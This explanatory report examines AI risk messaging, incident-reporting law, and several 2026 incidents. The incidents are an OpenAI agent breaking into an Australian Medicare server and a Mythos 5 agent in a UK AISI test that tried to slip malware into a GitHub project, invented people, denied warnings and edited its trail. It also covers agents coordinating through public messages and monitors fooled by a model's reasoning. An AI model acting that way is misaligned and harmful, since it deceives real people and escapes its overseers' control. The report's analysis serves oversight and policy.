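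Burnham read the directors' conclusion aloud to the committee, including the words "remain highly uncertain", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But he also used a shorter, much more dramatic phrase of his own, describing the world as approaching a dangerous tipping point and, at another moment, as already at one.

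News editors chose the prime minister's phrase "tipping point" for their headlines. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, used it in a headline within half an hour of the letter's publication. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) followed within about another 40 minutes. Neither headline misquoted him, but people who read only the headlines learned nothing about the directors' doubts.

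Reuters used "could" in its headline and gave the full qualification in the story, which was probably the best treatment the letter received in the press. The headline still sounded more confident than the letter, because "could" means only that something is possible. It left out the phrase "highly uncertain", which described how little confidence the directors had in their own judgement.

Other stories changed the wording further. The Associated Press report on WSOC-TV replaced "highly uncertain" with "not certain", which could describe someone who is 95% sure. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* kept the original words but applied them to the pace of progress, so readers could think the directors were unsure only about when capabilities would outpace oversight, not whether they would.

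ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* left the qualification out of both the headline and the story. It also presented AISI's hacking measurements as the basis for the warning. Those measurements indicated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February it was doubling in under five months. This is relevant to the danger, but it does not show that models can build their successors. The fuller accounts of the letter concentrate on automated research.

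The strongest version appeared in a Polish-language article, Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca*, which reported that Burnham's advisers thought AI was close to escaping human control. The directors had written about a possible future in which they had little confidence, but within a day or two, retelling had turned this into a forecast of something imminent.

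The qualification could have been lost without anyone lying, because Burnham chose a memorable phrase, editors had little space, and each writer worked partly from an earlier summary. AISI could have made it harder to lose by building it into the main claim. "We do not know whether oversight will keep up with AI" is shorter than what the directors wrote, and a journalist cannot remove the doubt without rewriting the sentence. It is also less alarming, which may be why officials trying to get a prime minister's attention would not choose it.

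### Criticism of the letter

Early commentators mostly criticised Burnham rather than the evidence. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought the prime minister's slowness to become concerned reflected poorly on him. Stuart Harvey, who heads a data company, told ITPro that Britain should go further and consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Neither man disputed the directors' figures.

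A more serious criticism is that much of the evidence came from companies with a stake in the subject. A developer that reports rapid progress in automated research may attract investors as well as regulators. The directors partly answer this criticism by warning readers where their figures came from, but the warning can't correct any exaggeration.

AISI also has an interest in the warning, because its budget and influence tend to grow when ministers worry about AI. It had been promised £120 million only five weeks earlier. That interest is a good reason to want someone outside AISI to check the evidence, but it does not make the warning wrong. Officials who had seen worrying evidence would be failing in their job if they kept quiet because the warning might benefit them.

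The letter can also look too vague to test. "Highly uncertain" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance, and a minister might respond very differently to each. The directors could have given a range, as weather forecasters and some intelligence analysts do. They may have thought that any number would be falsely precise, and that journalists would quote a single number and leave out the range.

This vagueness matters more if the government uses the warning to justify drastic measures. Burnham used it to argue for more openness from developers and for his proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact. A modest chance of losing control over AI is enough to justify cheap precautions such as better monitoring. A government that wanted to halt AI development would need much stronger evidence, because a mistake would do far more harm.

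### What makes a claim easier to judge

AISI's statements about Mythos Preview were easier to evaluate than the letter because they described more of the test conditions. A reader who knows that the range had no defenders can see why the result may not apply to a bank. The model's version, the state of its safeguards, the tools it could use and the limit on its computing power matter for the same reason. Scores from tests with different limits may not be comparable.

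Publishing the denominator of a percentage also helps readers judge its uncertainty. A result given as "3 of 10 runs" shows that the test was small, but "30%" does not. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gave AISI's result as 60 of 499 runs, so a reader could calculate an interval of roughly 9% to 15%. The letter's monitoring figures would be more informative if the public knew how many violations AISI had planted or identified, and how many kinds there were. Missing half of 20 violations would be much weaker evidence of a monitor's miss rate than missing half of 2,000.

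Institutes should also distinguish the uncertainty they can calculate from the uncertainty they can't. An interval can describe the random variation across ten attempts, but not the chance that models will find a way to interpret ambiguous experiments next year, or that a company has overstated its figures. For uncertainties like these, an institute has to explain its reasoning in words and admit where it is guessing.

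An institute helps readers even more if it states in advance what would change its mind. AISI made a specific, testable prediction that no model released in 2026 would beat Zero Energy, and it turned out to be wrong. The failure was bad news about hacking, but it also showed readers that AISI's experts had underestimated the models on this occasion.

The directors' letter listed several obstacles that might slow AI down. The accounts in Inc. Russia and ai-monitor mention no result that would have led the directors to withdraw the warning. They could, for example, have promised to reconsider if monitors caught nearly all known violations in realistic tests, or if the rate of improvement stayed flat for a year while companies kept automating their research. AISI planned to publish, within weeks, draft voluntary standards on monitoring, risk management and the transparency of automated research.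 If developers follow them and disclose comparable figures, the directors could be less uncertain in their next letter.

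## When companies must report an AI incident, and to whom

The EU and California require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The UK places no such duty on AI developers. The reports go to regulators or emergency officials rather than to AI security institutes, and the public rarely sees them.

| Rule | What counts | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Does the public see the report? |
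|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's part | No duty to publish it |
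| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, only an anonymised annual summary |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as in California | Developers of frontier models | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, starting from a reasonable belief | Probably not |
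| UK, existing network-security rules | Incidents that significantly disrupt an essential or digital service | The operator of the service | The regulator for its sector | 72 hours after it becomes aware | Not routinely |

### The EU's deadlines

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, by the law firm Freshfields, points out that this duty is separate from the one in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, and that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents deals only with Article 73.

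The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out the details of incident reporting for frontier models in the EU. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

The code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach can spread before officials hear about it, which may be why its deadline is shorter than the one for a death.

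The deadlines run from when the developer learns, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model played a part in the incident. The first report must cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, and how the developer has responded, but the analysis of the cause can come later. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

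The weak point is the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that a break-in that harmed nobody is not a serious incident. *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, listed the criteria for reporting among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

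The code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Under the code, developers include data on near misses only in reports on serious incidents, so a developer that has had near misses but no serious incident does not need to report them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and has a much higher threshold. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

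- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count)

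*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed.

The developer reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Under the enacted law, the developer has 15 days to report after discovering the incident, which can be months after it happened. A California State Assembly committee analysis instead counts the 15 days from the incident.

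The report can be short. Under the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. That last item is useful because several 2026 incidents involved models that companies were still testing. Large developers must also give the office confidential summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too.

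New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, and the deadline starts running earlier. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that companies will have 72 hours once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one definitely has. But the final text, signed in March 2026, brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two states will therefore probably receive reports of the same few events.

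Under New York's RAISE Act, companies will report incidents to a new office in the state's financial regulator. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original bill gave this role to the attorney general. The attorney general will still enforce the act, and IRMI, an insurance research company, notes that private individuals cannot sue under it. The new office can also write rules, which might settle some of the borderline cases.

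### What the UK requires

Britain's existing rules protect essential services such as energy and healthcare from disruption. Twelve regulators apply them, each in its own sector, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. An AI developer might have to report an outage of a service it runs, but not a hack its model carried out against someone else.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament at the end of November 2026, would bring more companies under these rules. It would also require a brief initial notification before the full report, as Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus* describes. Technology providers would have to tell customers about significant incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

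In a speech on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital ministry would develop ways to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* quotes him as saying that they would look in particular at how to contain an incident and support those affected. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that he also promised changes to the bill that would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses".

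The press release was more cautious. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government would "explore" strengthening the bill and "look at" how to report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement set no timetable and placed no obligation on AI developers. She warned that any reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident.

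A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. According to Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster LBC, the amended bill lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

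MPs debated the clause on 24 November. Miller writes that when the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. Miller also notes that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. The power to ask questions afterwards is useful, but the government can use it only if it knows that something has happened. Calls for a British law requiring developers to report incidents have grown since the summer.

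### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The company had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The article dates the breach to 19 June because it was already early morning in Australia.

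The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the country's health insurance scheme, Medicare. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review "found no evidence of patient records being accessed", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

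Nobody noticed the breach for 54 days. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while searching old records for misaligned behaviour, TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* reported. The company had billions of evaluation and training runs to review. It told the Australian government 30 days later and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

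The notification was an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, and called the delay unacceptable. He said Sam Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A government taskforce is examining whether anyone broke the law, and its findings will inform AI legislation that the government plans for 2027.

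OpenAI had published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September, with six example reports that did not include the Medicare breach. Under the framework, cases that affect another organisation go on a "Slow Track" to allow time to deal with security problems, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. That is reasonable for publication, but it doesn't explain why the victim had to wait a month.

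### Would any of the rules have helped?

The table shows what each rule would have required if the breach had counted under it. New York's law is included as if it were already in force, and the British row shows what would have applied if the agent had attacked a British service instead.

| Rule | Would the breach have counted? | Clock starts | First report due | Who would have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
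| EU code of practice | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 11 August | 16 August | AI Office |
| California | Almost certainly not | 11 August | 26 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Almost certainly not | 11 August, or earlier if OpenAI already had a reasonable belief | 14 August | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| UK | Probably not, and OpenAI would owe no report | When the victim becomes aware | 72 hours later | The sector's regulator |

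The EU has the best claim to a report. An agent that runs commands on a government server without permission has clearly breached the server's security. It is harder to say whether the breach was "serious", because the agent apparently took no personal data and disrupted nothing. OpenAI could also object that the victim was Australian and the model was in internal use. The code covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which weakens the objection about internal use, but lawyers still disagree about how far the Act applies to a company's own tests.

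If the code applied, OpenAI should have told the AI Office 25 days before Services Australia heard. The need to validate the facts would have been a weak reason for delay, since the code lets a developer report what it knows and note what is still missing. The Commission could also have enforced the duty, because its enforcement powers had taken effect nine days before OpenAI found the breach.

Commitment 9, the code's section on incidents, does not require a developer to tell the victim. EU officials might have warned the Australian government, but they would have had no deadline. A company could report to the AI Office on time while the hacked organisation kept using a vulnerable server.

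The breach falls well short of California's threshold, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. It doesn't fit the deception category either, because the agent got around an Australian agency's defences and is not known to have deceived OpenAI. New York sets a faster deadline, but its law probably does not cover the breach.

The British approach also fails because it relies on victims knowing about the incident. Services Australia had not detected the break-in and learned of it from OpenAI, so if the duty applied only to victims, the reporting period could not have begun before 11 September, when staff read the email. This is good evidence for Polo's criticism. The developer has the agent's records and will often be the only party that can find out what it did.

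### What Anthropic and Google disclosed

Anthropic disclosed its incidents within about ten days of finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for around three months or more. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in events going back to April. It found the breaches in a review of its cybersecurity evaluations, which it began after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). OpenAI did not trace that attack to its own agents until 20 July, so Anthropic's review cannot have started before then.

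Google's case is harder to judge because there seems to be no public date for when it learned of its breaches. In September, after a press report, it confirmed breaches that had taken place in May, at least three months earlier. It may have discovered them late, like Anthropic, or it may have known for months and disclosed them only because a journalist had found out. A regulator, unlike a journalist, could demand the date and fine the company for a false answer.

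OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and Meta has also disclosed an escape from a test environment, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't speed up detection, and slow detection accounts for most of the delay in the Medicare case and nearly all of it in Anthropic's. Such a deadline could even slow detection further, since a company that never reviews its records has nothing to report. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting must come with proper oversight of what agents do as they run. Her company sells security products, but she is right. A law could also require developers to review their agents' records at fixed intervals, or set the deadline from when a careful company would have noticed the incident.

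### Why the reports stay confidential

California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. State legislators and the governor can see the reports, but CalMatters (2025) reported that their copies may lack information that companies regard as trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual anonymised reports by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips (*California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*).

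Companies may report more candidly if competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers cannot read their reports, which is one reason for confidentiality. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies in another way, by taking the position in its guidance on high-risk systems that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm network act legal compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

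Candour matters most for near misses and doubtful cases, which a company can easily leave unreported. The need for candour is a weaker reason to keep a compulsory report secret forever, because the company must send it anyway.

The other reason is security. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email described a way to run commands on a government server without a password. Services Australia did not confirm the flaw for five days. If the email had been public from the start, anyone could have tried the same attack in those five days.

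This justifies delaying publication, but not preventing it. Once Services Australia had fixed the server, the main thing left to keep secret was how slowly everyone had reacted. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to reveal it, a concern about publicity as much as security. The public knows about the unread email and the nine-day wait because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents.

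Secrecy can also keep other developers from looking for similar incidents. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models because OpenAI had made the Hugging Face attack public. If OpenAI had sent only a confidential report to a state agency, Anthropic might have waited much longer to look, and the three organisations might still not know that an AI model had been in their systems. This is perhaps the best argument for publishing at least a short account of each incident as soon as it is safe.

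An anonymised annual summary is a poor substitute for the reports themselves. An incident from January could take a year to appear in it. Because there are so few frontier developers, a detailed description would often identify the company, so officials may have to leave out details that others could learn from. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also notes that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. If officials do nothing with a report and nobody else can read it, the duty to send it achieves very little.

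### What the institutes receive

None of these rules requires a company to send its report to an AI security institute. In the EU this matters little, because the AI Office receives the reports and also takes part in the institutes' network. California's law allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass reports to the federal government, so a report could reach CAISI, but only if state officials decided to send it. AISI has to rely on developers, the National Cyber Security Centre or the news to learn of incidents. The plans announced in October give it a role in responding to incidents but no right to be told about them.

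Even within one government, news of an incident can be slow to reach the right officials. The staff of Australia's AI Safety Institute were among the officials best placed to understand what an unsupervised agent had done, but the institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, at about the same time as the prime minister's office. By then, Services Australia's cybersecurity team had already validated the flaw with the help of its own testers.

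Late or missing reports also affect an institute's ordinary work. Evaluators who knew in August that an agent had responded to a refusal by breaking into a server could have included that situation in their next tests. AISI was among those testing GPT-6 Astra, which was weeks from release. An institute can ask a developer for its incident records under a voluntary agreement, and the developer may well agree, but the institute first has to know there is something to ask for.

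## How the UK institute disclosed its own incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's hacking tests targeted real people and organisations on the open internet without authorisation. AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs and found no evidence that they had harmed anyone.

### What the agents did

The test compared a new cyber range with an older one, using seven models. In each run, an agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

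Most of the unauthorised activity came from one agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. It searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for anything related to the exercise. It found a public software project and apparently mistook it for part of the test, according to a diagram from AISI's technical paper that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described on his blog.

The agent tried to slip malicious code into the project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to argue for its change. It sent messages meant to trick people, or their AI coding tools, into running harmful code. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used one of its invented people to support the denial. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

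A maintainer refused the change. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and ran it in an isolated environment. The diagram shows that the agent briefly had access to that environment.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing the accounts and material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The only run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved may have been connected to another run in a similar way. Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, reports that the Sol agent used access that another agent had left exposed, but what it set up never worked.

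### The conditions AISI chose

AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as evaluators often do. The agents therefore did not need to break out of any containment to reach strangers on the internet, and none of them tried to break into AISI's own systems.

AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But AISI found that agents sometimes went beyond the task even with correct instructions.

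AISI had not told the agents to leave strangers alone because it assumed that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend, did not need such an instruction. It also had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked. The 35-page technical paper lists five possible factors behind the behaviour, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Willison was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. Because the classifiers were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". He is right that AISI should have expected some trouble, but open access explains only how an agent could reach strangers, not why it would invent people to deceive them. Five of the seven models took no unauthorised action, though some may just have been less capable.

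AISI also had recent warnings. Its own report on cheating in hacking evaluations came out on 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action. A day earlier, OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, although it is unclear how much AISI knew about that when its test began. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

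### From the alert to the follow-up

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of the restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change. They declared a security incident, disabled internal access to the most capable models, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

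That hour excludes the time before anyone at AISI noticed the unauthorised activity, which began on 25 July, or on 26 July according to *Supply chains* in the AI Incident Database, a public list of incidents. The diagram's timeline of the main attack covers 34.5 hours. Before AISI stopped the agent, it had time to argue with a stranger on GitHub who had warned about malware, so that person very probably noticed the attack before AISI did.

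AISI told GitHub about the incident before publishing anything. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, and it suspended the account the agent had created, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The two organisations removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties, but its post of 4 August does not mention telling any regulator or police force.

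In the post, AISI promised three changes. Staff would have to justify giving agents internet access, new monitoring would be able to block an action during a test, and extra checks would confirm that agents could solve a task in the intended way. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. On 23 October, it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

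### How the denominator changes the story

AISI's main figure, 10 of 122 runs (8%), combines one model that misbehaved fairly often with several that never did. AISI also gives the number of runs for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine of those 10 runs were Mythos 5's.

| Models | Runs with unauthorised action | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
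|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8% | 5–14% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 1–15% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |

The technical paper, as Willison quotes it, gives the same totals of 122 runs and 19 actions. *Deviant Machines* (2026), an academic study of AI incidents, repeats the figures of 43 and 35 runs but takes them from AISI, so it does not confirm them independently.

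The 21% describes Mythos 5 better than the 8%, but only under AISI's unusual conditions. The intervals in the table are also too narrow. They assume that the runs were independent, but agents that found accounts from earlier runs had an opportunity that the earlier agents lacked.

The figure of 19 can also be misleading. AISI explains that the actions came mainly from one agent's sustained effort and were not separate incidents, but a reader who sees only the count might imagine 19 attacks. The "8% of runs" figure does not show that one of those runs contained a long campaign against real people.

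It would be even more useful to know how many runs had the faulty prompt, and how many of the ten bad runs did. Neither number is in AISI's post. If nine of the ten had it, AISI's mistake would explain much more of the behaviour than if only two did. The post's wording, "a number of runs" and "some runs", fits either case.

### How AISI worded the report

In its post, AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with caution because it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions and could not tell how likely they were elsewhere. AISI also did not know when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, included several of these caveats in its report.

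AISI also wrote in the post that it had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and it called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". This claim is fair because it concerns what AISI itself had seen. Lowenstein Sandler makes a safer historical claim, that the case is among the first publicly disclosed incidents in which an agent tried to deceive identified real people.

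AISI openly admits its main errors, which were allowing open internet access and lacking suitable monitoring, but its post describes some other parts of the incident too favourably. It calls the test a "controlled evaluation", although the agents could email strangers. It also presents the discovery as exactly the kind of work AISI exists to do, although AISI had set out to measure hacking ability and found the deception because a general security system detected odd traffic three days after the activity began.

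The post also says near the top that the agents' attempts "were unsuccessful". Further down, it mentions that some actions had a limited effect in the real world and refers readers to the technical paper. Someone who read only the post would learn that a member of the public had opened the code safely, but not that the agent had briefly got into that person's isolated environment. AISI did not hide this, since it published the paper alongside the post, but it should have put such an important detail in the version most people would read.

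### The headlines

Some headlines made the incident sound milder than it was. CIR Magazine's headline, *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, does not indicate that an agent had tried to deceive real people, although the article mentions that real people were involved.

Other coverage made the incident sound wilder. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* is measured, but the word "rogue" in its title suggests that the agents had abandoned their task. In AISI's account, the agent deceived people because it was still trying to complete it.

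Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) also connected the incident with the earlier ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. That connection is useful, but it can hide the fact that AISI, unlike the two companies, had deliberately given its agents internet access.

Constellation Research's headline, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried ...*, does not show that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19. It also describes every action as an attack, although leaving a message for another agent is hardly one.

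The most informative of these headlines was iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, which names the model, the targets and the setting. The line below it was less accurate because it described Mythos 5 as lacking safety filters. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, but the model still had the training meant to make it behave well, so its behaviour is more worrying than the phrase implies.

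### Was it publicity for the developers?

Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the developers' earlier disclosures were a publicity stunt, and Constellation Research asked in a headline whether they reflected real worry or were marketing. The suspicion is understandable, since such disclosures also advertise how powerful a model is.

The AISI incident is a poor fit for the idea that incident disclosures are advertising. AISI does not sell models, and its report made Mythos 5 look dishonest as well as capable. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its security, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed out that the model "had been deliberately given internet access", which defends the company more than it advertises the model.

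AISI can benefit from alarming findings too, but this one showed that it had been careless with powerful models that companies had entrusted to it. If AISI had only wanted publicity, it could have chosen a less embarrassing finding.

### Why Mythos 5 carried on

In August, AISI could not tell whether the agent knew that its targets were real. AISI researchers later tried to find out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They used compaction, in which an agent on a long task periodically replaces the full record of its work with a shorter summary.

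The researchers took the record from the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code and produced such a summary. The original wording misleadingly called real people "personas", so they replaced it with neutral wording. They also added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. In some trials they let the model continue the task in a simulation without internet access. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

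With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But while carrying out the task, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, even with all 16 clarifications. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 trials.

The researchers attribute this to "motivated reasoning", meaning the model seemed to favour conclusions that would let it finish its task. For instance, it took a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fake, but many real programmers have such files. It also treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated.

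Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they would answer that the attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

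These experiments make it harder to blame the incident mainly on the faulty prompts. But each trial started when the agent was already well into its attack, so the trials are better evidence that Mythos 5 would not stop than of why it started.

A second experiment is more useful on that point. The researchers put models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting after earlier attempts had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%.

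Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, which may be the only reason for this apparently huge improvement. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Mythos 5.1. Both sets of tests show an improvement, but its size depends on the test.

The findings also complicate AISI's plan to monitor its tests live. Anthropic found that one of its own monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. Blocking traffic to unapproved addresses does not depend on how the model explains its actions, so AISI needs strict network controls as well as a monitor that reads what the agent writes.

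### Can AISI investigate itself?

AISI designed the test, decided which actions counted as unauthorised, investigated what had gone wrong and wrote the report. It had a reason to emphasise the model's strange behaviour and play down its own mistakes. In Britain, a separate government branch investigates plane crashes because an airline investigating its own crash would have the same conflict of interest.

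There are good reasons to believe most of AISI's account. It published within a week of the alert, whereas OpenAI took 30 days just to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. It admitted embarrassing errors and gave readers enough figures to calculate a worse rate than the one it highlighted. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) praised the depth and clarity of the technical paper. The consultancy also praised OpenAI and Anthropic for their openness.

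AISI could not easily have kept the incident secret. The malicious change was on a public website, where someone had already identified it as malware, and GitHub had its own records. Anthropic and OpenAI also knew what their models had done, and Noqta reports that OpenAI published a parallel disclosure. Any of these parties could have contradicted a false account.

This makes the account of what happened on GitHub quite trustworthy. It gives much less support to AISI's account of its internal decisions, which outsiders could not check. The August post leaves out who approved open internet access, whether anyone objected, and whether staff reconsidered it after the Hugging Face attack.

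AISI also checked its earlier tests for similar behaviour. iTnews reported that it scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, but the August post mentions only that an audit was under way. Anthropic gave more detail about its own search. Its first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and in September it reported that the review had found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious.

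AISI had a good reason to withhold the complete transcripts, which could identify the people the agent targeted. For the later investigation, only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read them unredacted. This was sensible, but it meant that the two organisations most closely involved controlled the best evidence.

Anthropic and AISI agreed that the model's reasoning was biased. Their agreement is some evidence that it was, because Anthropic had a reason to blame AISI's test conditions and AISI had a reason to blame Anthropic's model. But AISI needs Anthropic's cooperation to test future models, and it used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to classify the results of its experiments.

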